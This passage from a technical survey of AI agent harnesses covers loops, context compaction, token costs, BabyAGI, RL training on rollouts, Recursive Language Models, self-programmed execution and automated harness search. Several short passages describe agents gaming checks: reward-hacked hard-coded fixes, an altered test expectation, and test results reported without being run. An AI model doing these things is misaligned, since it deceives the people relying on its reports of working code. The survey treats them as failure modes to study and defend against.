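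The formalism also distinguishes a plain chain from a loop. A completion can change the stored text in either, but it can change the part of the state that records which step comes next only in a loop.

O'Connor proves that a single recursive function can run any computable agentic machine. The function computes the prompt, calls the model, applies the harness function, and then either halts or calls itself with the new state. The loop is therefore the same in every harness, and the differences are in *p* and *h*. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides this design work into six parts: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification and governance. The short loop above has at least a primitive version of each. For example, `shorten` handles observation, `TOOLS` action, and `allowed` a small part of governance.

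That list does not include planning. Weng (2023) treats planning as a component of an agent, but one of the methods she describes is simply telling the model to think step by step. The repair loop has no code that makes a plan, so any plan is one that the model wrote and the harness kept in the context.

### What the harness keeps

The harness can give the model a memory in several ways. The simplest is to resend the whole history, as a chatbot does. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, points out that client libraries do this for the developer, so the model appears to receive only the newest message.

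Eventually the history outgrows the context window. Even before that, irrelevant text may make the output worse, as Xia and colleagues apparently found when they merged four answers into one context. A common remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the history with a summary written by a model. The summary may omit a detail that matters later. In the repair task, it could keep the note "fixed the leap-year rule" but omit that the first fix broke the test for 1900.

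A harness can also delete individual results. O'Connor built one in which GPT-5.4 could request a tool result for a single turn. The harness then deleted the result unless the model had saved part of it. At medium reasoning effort, this agent used 51 million tokens on SWE-bench Lite, while OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, used 156 million with the same model. They solved 171 and 172 of the 300 problems, respectively. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, O'Connor's agent used 7 million tokens against Codex CLI's 51 million, but it solved fewer tasks at that setting. The possible causes O'Connor lists include excessive deletion, different prompts and the effort of using an unfamiliar programming language.

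Information that has to outlast a session can go into files or a database. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* (de hÓra) describes a system of many agents in which such records provide the continuity between sessions. Each new session, including one that follows a crash, begins with a command that loads the agent's identity, current task, stage of work and waiting messages.

Many current models write out their reasoning before each answer or tool call, and the harness also determines whether to keep that reasoning in later contexts. ReAct kept every thought. If the harness drops the reasoning, the model can see in the next call that it changed a line but not that it considered and rejected another fix, so it may try the rejected fix later. Keeping the reasoning adds tokens to every later call. The choice can affect benchmark scores as well as cost.

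A subagent is a second loop, with its own context, that does part of the task and returns a report. Suppose a search through a code repository takes ten turns and adds 20,000 tokens. If a subagent does the search and returns a 500-token report, each later call in the main loop has 19,500 fewer input tokens, which saves 585,000 tokens over 30 more turns. However, the main loop then has to work from the report without the evidence behind it.

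### The cost of resending

Resending the history makes long runs expensive. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the first call contains 2,000, the second 4,000 and the fortieth 80,000. The total over *n* turns is 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or 1.64 million input tokens for 40 turns. Only 80,000 of these are new, and the rest are repeats. Doubling the run to 80 turns roughly quadruples the total, to 6.48 million.

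Caching lowers the cost of resending the same context. When a context begins with the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can reuse stored intermediate results for those tokens and charge less for them. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the 40 turns cost as much as 236,000 full-price input tokens, about a seventh of the cost without caching. The model still receives the whole context, so caching doesn't let more fit in the window. If the harness edits an early message, it loses the discount on everything after that message.

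Compaction reduces the number of tokens. Suppose the harness replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary after every ten turns. The first ten turns use 110,000 input tokens, and each later group of ten uses 130,000. Making the three summaries takes another 64,000, so 40 turns use 564,000 in total.

| Policy over 40 turns | Input tokens sent | Equivalent full-price tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|
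| Resend everything | 1,640,000 | 236,000 |
| Summarise every ten turns | 564,000 | about 134,000 |

Compaction saves about two thirds of the input cost without caching, but only about 43% with it. Each summary also uses some output tokens, whose cost the table leaves out. Caching therefore weakens the financial case for frequent summaries, and the better reasons for them are the size of the window and the quality of the output. O'Connor likewise found much smaller savings in dollars than in tokens, because most of the tokens saved were cheap cached input.

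### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Two small projects brought loops to wide attention in spring 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, built BabyAGI after noticing that people were following ChatGPT's instructions. He recalls on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public* that he asked himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?"

The project's description, which Konwinski (2023), in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, reproduces, sets out an infinite loop over a list of tasks. In simplified form:

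```python
while True:
    task   = tasks.pop(0)
    past   = memory.similar_to(task)
    result = call_model(EXECUTE + objective + past + task)
    memory.store(task, result)
    tasks += call_model(CREATE + objective + result + tasks)
    tasks  = call_model(PRIORITISE + objective + tasks)
```

The memory is a database called Pinecone, which finds earlier results related to the current task. Nakajima called the execution, creation and prioritisation steps agents, but they are three prompts to the same OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which he listed for all three in a tweet quoted by the newsletter Everyday AI. The first version had fewer than 150 lines of code, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*.

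BabyAGI's script fixes the order of the three calls, and no output can end the run, so the model has less control over the steps than in ReAct. But it has more control over the tasks, which it writes and sorts, so it largely determines what the system works on. When Nakajima set the objective of making as many paperclips as possible, the model described this as dangerous in an early output and proposed creating safety protocols first. The script only creates, sorts and executes tasks, so that priority most likely came from the model's training.

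The description of the basic design lists only two outside services, the model and the database, so executing a task meant producing text about it. The system could remove a task such as "contact ten suppliers" from its list even though nobody had contacted a supplier.

AutoGPT, by Toran Richards, was closer to ReAct. Its prompt gave the model a role, a set of goals and a fixed list of commands. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* reproduces a version from LangChain that requires replies only in JSON, a structured text format that a program can parse. The harness ran the command in each reply and put the result into the next prompt. In the original demonstration, which Latent Space quotes, the role was an AI that would run businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth", but the results fell far short of that goal.

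BabyAGI may well be the system in the Twitter thread that the forum commenter pointed to in 2023. Nakajima announced it in Twitter threads, and its design circulated as a diagram. The timing also fits, since the tweet listing its three agents dates from 3 April and Max H's essay, which contains the same remark, was online by 5 April. But the commenter didn't name Nakajima or BabyAGI, and other people were posting similar systems in those weeks.

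### How loops fail

A loop can get stuck repeating the same steps. Yao and colleagues examined 50 ReAct runs on HotpotQA that ended in a wrong answer and attributed 47% of them to reasoning errors. This category included a frequent pattern in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. In the repair task, the model might request `calendar_rule.py`, receive an error because the file is named `calendar_rules.py`, and request the same wrong name again. Each repetition adds another copy to the context, which can make the next one more likely. A harness can compare each request with the previous ones and append a warning, or it can limit the number of turns. Yao and colleagues' limit of seven steps lost them few correct answers, because fewer than 1% of their correct runs used all seven.

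These figures come from a 2022 model that learned the format from a few examples, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents get stuck. But the loop did replace one kind of error with another in these tests. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model used thoughts alone, and none of the failures in the ReAct sample.

An agent can also lose its goal. If the user's instruction not to change the tests appears only in the first message, compaction may drop it. Twenty turns later, the model could change a test's expected answer from 366 to 365 instead of fixing the library. The harness can prevent this loss by keeping the original task word for word and summarising only what follows. BabyAGI avoided it by putting the objective into every prompt, though nothing in the script stopped the task list from filling up with side issues.

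Because a reply without a tool call ends the run, a model can stop too early. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues list legitimate reasons for a model to stop: it has enough information to answer, it needs something only the user can supply, or it has made reasonable efforts to get past an obstacle. A model can misjudge any of these. Sequoia Capital describes agents of 2023 that tried to open a tweet, received a "403: Unauthorized" error and did not work out that they needed to log in. For code, the harness can run the tests whenever the model stops and, if any fail, append the output and continue, so that the model can't end the run while tests are failing.

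Mistakes that produce no error message are harder to catch. Later calls include every earlier output in their input, so a wrong conclusion in the third turn can affect the thirtieth. Yao and colleagues attributed 23% of ReAct's failures to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble finding a new approach. Compaction can make such errors last longer. For example, a summary might include the wrong conclusion that the fault is in `dates.py` after the harness has deleted the test output that contradicted it.

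## Models trained to run the loop or to write it

A developer who sees a loop request the same wrong file name five times can add a check to the harness. A company that trains the model can instead run the loop on thousands of tasks and adjust the weights so that runs like the successful ones become more likely. If that works, the model stops repeating the mistake and the developer can delete the check.

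### Reinforcement learning on whole runs

This training samples complete runs, which researchers call rollouts. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from the company behind the Cursor editor, describes a rollout as a series of actions, each with one or more tool calls, and the responses to those calls. Composer 2 can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. In this kind of training, the reward often comes only at the end of a run, for example 1 if a set of hidden tests passes and 0 if it doesn't.

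Suppose a trainer runs the `dates.py` task eight times with the same weights, and two runs succeed. The average reward is 0.25. A common method gives each run an advantage, which is its reward minus that average, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the tokens the model wrote in successful runs more likely and those it wrote in failed runs less likely. It skips the tool outputs, because the model didn't write them. If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the trainer needs tasks the model can solve only some of the time.

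A model can learn to check its work without being rewarded for checking. Suppose half of the runs include an extra test after the last edit, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the others. The average reward is 0.4, so runs with the extra test have an average advantage of +0.2 and the others −0.2. Over many tasks, the model learns to test its work more often. It learns to write a plan, or to try a second approach after an error, in the same way wherever that raises the success rate. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, a strong coding agent has to explore the code, write its own tests and keep its changes minimal, all of which are needed less in more constrained settings such as competitive programming.

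In the repair loop, the programmer made `edit_file` rerun the tests after every change. A model trained to test its changes would probably rerun the tests even with a plain editing tool, but it might sometimes skip them, whereas the harness reruns them every time.

Training also reinforces steps that didn't help. A pointless search in a successful run gets the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug, and only averaging over many runs corrects this. Worse, a patch that returns a hard-coded 366 earns the full reward if the hidden tests don't expose it, so training can also reinforce faking a fix.

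Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, built defences against such reward hacking into several stages of their training system. They trained a Qwen model inside three existing coding harnesses without changing how the harnesses ran, so the training used the kind of loop that developers use. Each training update requires the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, in the exact context it had at the time. A harness that summarises or reformats old messages destroys that record. Du and colleagues solved this by placing a proxy between harness and model that stores the raw output of every call.

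The harness can also change during training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) presents HarnessAdapt-RL, which trains a coding model by reinforcement learning while revising its skills (written guidance), tools and hooks (code that runs automatically at set points). The experiments compared models trained with three kinds of written guidance and evaluated without it. Models trained with "mechanism-level" skills did best. Training had apparently moved some of the guidance into the weights. This comparison covers only kinds of guidance, so it doesn't show how much of a harness could be moved this way.

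Models can also be trained to delegate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the only industrial system reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) whose developer explicitly discloses training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. An orchestrator could easily appear productive by starting subagents that achieve nothing, so the training uses a metric called Critical Steps to distinguish this from real parallel progress. Moonshot's figures describe the size of the swarm but give little evidence of its quality, and outsiders can't reproduce the training from what the company has published.

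Other researchers leave the main model's weights alone and train a helper. According to *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), research shifted towards this approach in 2025, moving from search tools that only answer queries to subagents that explore and plan over several turns. In one design, a search subagent collects documents, a frozen model answers the question from them, and the subagent gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Here a second trained model replaces ordinary retrieval code in the harness.

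### Recursive Language Models

In all of these systems, the harness still determines how a completed turn leads to the next one. A model can take over part of that job by writing code that makes further model calls. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies this to inputs too long for the context window.

A Recursive Language Model (RLM) stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it into the context. In simplified form:

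```python
session = start_python(prompt=user_input, ask=sub_model)
history = [describe(session)]
while "Final" not in session:
    code    = call_model(history)
    printed = session.run(code)
    history += [code, describe(printed)]
return session["Final"]
```

`describe` gives the model only the input's length and a short piece of its beginning, so even ten million tokens of input take up almost no room in the model's context. The model writes code to examine the input, cut it into pieces and send pieces to further calls through `ask`. It stores the results in variables and ends the run by setting the variable `Final`.

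The model can write code that calls a language model inside a loop. With an ordinary subagent tool, it has to write out each request, so the length of its output limits how many it can make. With a loop, it can ask a question about each of 1,000 entries in two lines of code. It can also use a nested loop to compare all 499,500 pairs of entries, though that many calls would be expensive.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested this on questions whose answers depend on nearly all pairs of entries in a 32,000-token input. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 58.0 as an RLM, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. A version without sub-calls scored 43.9, so most of the gain came from letting the model process the text with code. Allowing the sub-calls to be RLMs, to a depth of three, raised the score to 76.0.

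The RLM with one level of sub-calls correctly answered 91.3% of questions about collections of 1,000 documents. But OpenCode, a conventional coding agent, reached 94.0% with GPT-5 when it received the documents as a file. Keeping the text out of the context was apparently enough for that task.

A model needs skill to write its own orchestration. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored only 23.1 on the pairs task, and deeper recursion made it worse on average. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute this to frequent syntax errors in its programs, which spread to the sub-calls. Good models need help too. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as an RLM, and 65.6% as an RLM with hints on how to split up the tasks. In the mathematics part, the RLM scored 5.6% without hints and 32.0% with them, against 26.0% for the plain model. Overall, the researchers'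 few lines of hints improved the score more than letting the model write its own orchestration did.

Training can supply some of this skill. The same researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 selected runs of the much larger Qwen3-Coder. Its results as an RLM improved by a median of 28.3% across four benchmarks, although the training tasks were unrelated to the benchmarks. It also ran more than three times faster because it made fewer mistakes. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on inputs of 64,000 tokens, and the improvement carried over to harder inputs of a million tokens.

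*Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains a model to write the harness. On new problems from 19 families of tasks, the model's proposed harnesses scored an average of 0.304 before training, 0.400 after fine-tuning and 0.501 after reinforcement learning. In another test, adding an instruction to combine helper functions raised the score of one trained version but lowered the score of the version trained by reinforcement learning.

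### Output that runs as the orchestrator

An RLM still has a fixed outer loop. After each piece of code runs, the harness makes the next main call and determines what the history contains. O'Connor's self-programmed execution (SPE) removes that loop. The harness prompts the model to complete a program, then runs it. The program must make the call for any further turn itself and supply the text for it, so the model writes the orchestration policy and the harness only executes it.

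In an agentic machine, an SPE state is one from which a single model output can reach any state of the machine, or of an equivalent copy inside it. O'Connor proves that "call the model, then run its output as a program" is such a state. This holds because every state of this machine is a program paused just before a model call. The model can output the text of any such program, and running that text puts the machine in that state.

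One output can therefore set up any orchestration that a computer could carry out over the same interface to the model, including a ReAct loop, BabyAGI's task list or a fixed chain. The theorem establishes that a model can write the policy. It doesn't make new kinds of orchestration possible, because a programmer could have written any of the model's programs in advance. It also doesn't show that a model is good at choosing between the existing kinds.

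When a system runs model output as a program, the next context usually contains the previous program, so running the new, longer program would repeat all the old file edits and shell commands. O'Connor designed SPELL, a dialect of Lisp in which only the last expression of a program can act on the outside world. Once the model adds something after a command, that command stays in the context as text but does nothing.

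The model can still use only the functions the runtime offers. If the user grants functions for reading files but none for writing them or running commands, no program can edit the library. Within those limits, the user gives up some control because a SPELL program can remove things from its own context. O'Connor warns that this could worsen accidents or misuse when dangerous functions are available.

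### The failing test without a fixed loop

For the third version of the repair task, the harness sends the task once and runs whatever program comes back. In Python-like notation (SPELL looks quite different), the first output might be:

```python
files  = read_with_imports("dates.py")
drafts = [ask_copy("Repair the date rule.", files) for _ in range(3)]
good   = [d for d in drafts if run_all_tests(d)]
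if good:
    apply(good[0])
    finish("Repaired. All tests pass.")
else:
    next_call(task + files + "These patches failed: " + str(drafts))
```

`ask_copy` makes a separate call with a fresh context, and `next_call` sends text to the model and runs the reply as a new program. Here the model has written a small chain that requests three patches and tests them. It has also set the stopping condition and chosen what the next context will contain if all three patches fail.

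The program doesn't have to include `run_all_tests`. It could apply the first draft and report that all tests pass, inventing the result as in the three-line script. SPELL allows a programmer who doesn't want to rely on the model to wrap the agent in an outer program that reruns the tests after `finish`, but part of the orchestration is then fixed again.

This version also makes it harder to say what counts as glue code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's internal capabilities, the infrastructure that developers supply, and the code that an agent creates and runs during a task. The eight lines above connect calls and tools, as glue code does, but the model wrote them for this one bug.

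### What existing models did with the freedom

No model had been trained for SPE or SPELL when O'Connor ran the experiments, so each had to learn the language from its instructions. Six models attempted 32 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 31 problems from SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | Terminal-Bench solved (of 32) | Runs ending in an error | SWE-bench Lite solved (of 31) | Runs ending in an error |
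|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 13 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

With so few tasks, the difference between 17 and 12 could easily be chance. The errors are more informative. Some of the open models' failures came from breaking explicit rules in the instructions, for example by trying to read a file outside the last expression. A seventh model, Claude Fable 5, solved the most SWE-bench Lite problems (18), but its provider's refusals ended 7 of its 32 Terminal-Bench runs.

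The SPELL agent fell furthest behind OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the same GPT-5.4 model, on tasks that involve operating simulated everyday apps. It solved 24 of 57, while Codex CLI solved 36. On questions about long documents, it got 122 of 200 right and Codex CLI got 135. These results don't show how much of the gap comes from the idea of SPE and how much from the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar language. Codex CLI is also a mature harness that probably matches the way OpenAI trained GPT-5.4.

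O'Connor then tested whether GPT-5.4 could write more elaborate orchestration when asked. In an auction, the agent had to collect sealed bids from three fresh copies of the model and name the winner. In a game of telephone, it had to pass a sentence through a loop of eight copies, each of which reworded it. In twenty questions, it had to hide an animal's name from the copies guessing it. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all 8 auctions, 4 of 8 telephone games and 7 of 8 rounds of twenty questions.

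A harder variant required asynchronous delegation, in which several agents run at once and send each other messages. GPT-5.4 managed valid orchestration in 9 of 24 trials, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22 of 24. The comparison is flawed because GPT-5.6 Sol scored the trials, including its own, and because a 900-second time limit stopped eight of GPT-5.4's trials but didn't work for the first twelve of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The time limit can't explain the whole gap. One of the eight stopped trials was already among the 9 valid ones, so GPT-5.4 would have reached at most 16 even if the other seven had succeeded.

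On the ordinary coding benchmarks, GPT-5.4 hardly ever used these abilities. In 1,125 recorded runs it never started a fresh copy of itself, and its single attempt to contact another agent failed because no such agent existed. In a further test, adding instructions to orchestrate several agents had no effect on the 29 completed runs. The model mostly rebuilt the familiar loop, with one model call per turn, several tool calls in each turn, and some pruning of old results. It very probably wouldn't have written the program with three drafts in the previous example, although it was able to. Keeping to the loop may have been the right choice, since nothing in the experiments shows that delegation would have helped on those tasks.

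### Will better models make harnesses unnecessary?

Some researchers expect models to take over most of the work that harness engineers now do. O'Connor observes that custom workflows mostly recombine a few building blocks, which a model could learn to choose between. He cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as precedent for end-to-end learning surpassing human design, though he leaves open whether that will happen here. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab hope that training models to work as RLMs will become a new way to scale them up.

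Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, think the trend points the other way. They write that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code's harness as its models improved, rather than removing them, and that automated harness search still produces large gains with the best models. They also argue that a model receives only the context the harness builds, keeps nothing between calls, and can't respond to an error unless the harness reports it. They conclude that error recovery is a property of the harness and that a better model doesn't improve it.

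The structural argument shows that some code must always carry results back to the model, but not that a person has to write the rules for what happens next. Under SPE, the model's own output builds the next context and handles the errors, so error recovery can improve with a better model. In one of O'Connor's games of twenty questions, a GPT-5.6 Sol worker sent its question to an agent that didn't exist. The runtime returned an error, and the worker's next program used the right name.

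O'Connor's benchmark runs offer some support for absorption. Besides Codex CLI and SPELL, he tried mini-swe-agent, which has a fixed loop and a single tool, the shell. With GPT-5.4 at medium effort, it solved 168 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite problems, almost as many as the other two. On the full set of 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, it solved 44, Codex CLI 39 and SPELL 36. For this model and these tasks, a product's more elaborate harness added little or nothing over a plain loop. But at high effort, Codex CLI rose to 185 on SWE-bench Lite while SPELL stayed at 171, so the harness still mattered when the model did more reasoning.

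Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this tendency, and the resets became unnecessary, according to Zapvol's *Managed Agents*, a vendor's account of the same case. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the general point that harnesses contain assumptions about what Claude can't do, and that these become outdated as it improves.

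Yet the company kept building harnesses. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that security and scaling became harder as agents ran longer and used more systems. Harnesses often ran in the same container as the agent's files and code, close to the user's credentials, and if the container failed, the whole run was lost. The newer design runs the harness separately from the sandbox that executes code and keeps the session in a log that the program can only add to. Anthropic sells this design as a service, so it has a commercial reason to call it necessary, but the problems are real and training can't solve them. Although a model can learn not to stop early, it can't preserve a log through a crash or put a password out of its own reach by producing better text.

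## The effort of writing the code and of training the model

The 2023 forum commenter compared the hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars behind GPT-4 with a single developer writing a Python script. That comparison mixes four kinds of expense and effort: the money a company has already spent on training the model, the work of getting a first script to run, the work of making it dependable, and the price of the model calls each time someone uses it. People who build agents do the work on the script and pay for the calls directly, but they contribute to the cost of training only through the price of those calls.

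### The cost of training

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in electricity and hardware depreciation. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million, but its owner could use it again.

A developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development, including this work, cost $90 million. In the four models they studied closely, hardware made up 47–64% of the total development cost and staff most of the rest. If GPT-4 falls in that range, its development cost roughly $140–190 million, excluding the acquisition of training data.

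OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, so "hundreds of engineers" is about right as a headcount. But Cottier and colleagues assume the typical contributor spent about 20% of a full-time job on the model, which is equivalent to about 57 full-time workers. The commenter may therefore have overstated the labour, but "millions of dollars" is much too low for the computing bill.

These estimates cover models up to the end of 2023. The cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend continued from GPT-4, the most expensive training run of autumn 2026 would cost about $860 million, with a range of $450 million to $1.7 billion across the interval. This extrapolation does not estimate the cost of any actual model. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training costs of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus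 4.6, which ran many of the agents described below.

Even less is public about the share that goes to training on tool use. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, it was about 0.1%. Those were small jobs by present standards. Reinforcement learning on whole runs requires generating thousands of long attempts, so the old percentages are a poor guide to current models.

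### The cost of a script and the cost of relying on it

The commenter was right about the effort of writing a first script, which is still small. BabyAGI had fewer than 150 lines, and the repair loop for `dates.py` has about fifteen.

Harrison Chase of LangChain told VentureBeat that running a model in a loop with tools sounds simple but is hard to do reliably. He thinks AutoGPT had the same architecture as today's leading agents but faded because the models of 2023 weren't good enough. If he is right, more engineering on AutoGPT's harness would have been largely wasted. The effort needed to make a harness dependable therefore depends on the model, and for some models no reasonable amount is enough.

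Osmani describes the work in *Agent Harness Engineering*. If an agent breaks a project's conventions, the engineer adds the convention to a file of instructions. If it runs a destructive command, the engineer adds a hook that blocks the command. If it loses track of its progress in a 40-step task, the engineer adds a separate planner, and if it keeps declaring broken code finished, the engineer feeds the type checker's errors back into its loop. Each fix may need only a few lines, but somebody has to find the failure in the logs and check that the fix doesn't break something else, so the number of lines is a poor measure of the effort.

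The running cost depends on the harness as well as the model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in four harnesses on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The harness that used the most tokens needed 679,000 per attempt and had a success rate of 74.6%, while the one that used the fewest needed 461,000 and had a success rate of 75.6%. For a company that runs such an agent thousands of times a day, using almost a third fewer tokens matters more than the one-off cost of writing the script.

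Across all users, running costs can exceed the cost of training. Menlo Ventures estimated annualized spending on AI coding applications at $34 billion, about twenty times the upper end of the extrapolated cost range for a single training run. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the spending covers many models and includes the sellers' other costs and profits.

### LangChain's manual tuning

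*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by working on the harness while keeping the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain is about twelve more tasks solved.

The team recorded a trace of every run, with the model's outputs and the tool results. Several agents searched the traces for errors in parallel, and another combined their findings. The team then changed the prompt, the tools or the middleware, which is code that runs before or after a model call or tool call.

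The agent most often failed because it wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain added instructions to plan, build, test and fix. It also added middleware that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work against the task. Other middleware lists the available directories and tools at the start and warns the agent when time is running out. A loop detector counts edits to each file and eventually suggests a new approach, because in some traces the agent had tried ten or more small variations on the same broken solution.

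The team also changed how much reasoning the model did. The agent scored only 53.9% with the highest setting throughout, because it ran out of time on many tasks. With the second-highest setting it scored 63.6%, almost ten points more. Using the highest setting for planning and final checks, and the second-highest in between, gave the final score of 66.5%. Trivedy doesn't say which setting produced the original 52.8%, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the new code.

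LangChain also tuned and scored the agent on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar ones. It has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product that stores the traces, though that doesn't make the result false.

Some of this effort will have to be repeated for other models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the harness, a score Trivedy attributes to the lack of similar tuning for Claude. He also expects better models to make guards such as the loop detector unnecessary. The post gives no figure for the hours or money spent on tuning.

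### Letting a model revise the harness

A coding agent can do much of this work itself. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, present a search in which Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, writes new harnesses for a model whose weights stay fixed. In simplified form:

```python
archive = [evaluate(h) for h in starting_harnesses]
for _ in range(20):
    for harness in coding_agent(read=archive, write=3):
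        if loads_correctly(harness):
            archive.append(evaluate(harness))
return best(archive)
```

`evaluate` runs the harness on a set of tasks and saves its code, scores and traces. The coding agent chooses what to read in these files, works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes new ones. Lee and colleagues cite *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), by Hu, Lu and Clune, as earlier work in which a "meta-agent" programs new agents based on previous discoveries. Meta-Harness differs mainly in that its agent can inspect earlier attempts more freely.

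One evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of records, far more than fits into a context window, so the agent searches the files with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. The agent needs the traces in these files to find out why a harness failed, since the score shows only that it did. On a text classification task, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read the traces, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had code, scores and summaries.

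On Terminal-Bench 2, Meta-Harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. The better of the two human-written harnesses it started from had scored 74.7%, so the search gained one or two tasks, again on tasks it had used for tuning. The results on unseen data are more convincing. For text classification, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on separate test data, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. On 200 new olympiad-level mathematics problems, a harness that retrieved solved examples improved five models by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval, but beat standard keyword retrieval by only 1.3 points.

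A typical search evaluates about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours. *HERO* (2026) used a smaller search, in which GPT-5 wrote three candidates per round for four to eleven rounds and learned from 50 to 100 examples.

Lin and colleagues paired each change in their search with a testable prediction. They began with a harness whose only tool was the shell. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice, a second agent diagnosed the failures, and a third edited the harness. For every edit, this third agent recorded which tasks it expected to fix and which it might break. In the next round, the system compared these predictions with the results and reversed edits that hadn't worked. The editing agent could not change the scoring code or raise the model's reasoning effort, so the search avoids the ambiguity in LangChain's result.

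The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. The new tools, middleware and long-term memory each improved the original harness when added alone, but the new system prompt made it worse. The agent was fairly good at predicting fixes but bad at predicting regressions.

The search required at least 1,780 task attempts. If each attempt used about 526,000 tokens, as the starting harness did on SWE-bench Verified, together they used about 940 million. At an assumed average price of $1 to $5 per million tokens, they cost between $900 and $4,700, not counting the two agents that diagnosed failures and made edits. Even if the true figure was ten times higher, the search cost about a thousandth as much as GPT-4's final training run.

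But the harness takes little effort to write here partly because somebody has already trained a model that can write it. Lee and colleagues think that their method became practical only after coding agents improved greatly around early 2026. Some of the effort that used to go into the glue code has therefore moved into training. *WHALE* (2026) combines Meta-Harness and training of the model's weights in one process.

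### Do the improvements carry over to new tasks?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, argue that the gains credited to such searches really come from trying many times. They compared the method of Lin and colleagues with simpler ways of using the same number of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. The table gives averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with a limit of five attempts or rounds.

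| Method | No tests available | Tests available, at least one of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Even without tests, having the model choose among its own five independent attempts still worked better than revising a shared harness. The second column assumes that somebody can run the benchmark's own tests and keep a solution that passes. Users often have no such tests, but the assumption is the same for all the methods.

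Wang and colleagues also revised the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. This is evidence against a large general improvement, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. They also ran a weaker version of the method, with five rounds instead of ten and one attempt per task in each round. They had disabled the part that collects ideas from public coding agents, to keep benchmark-specific solutions out of the comparison.

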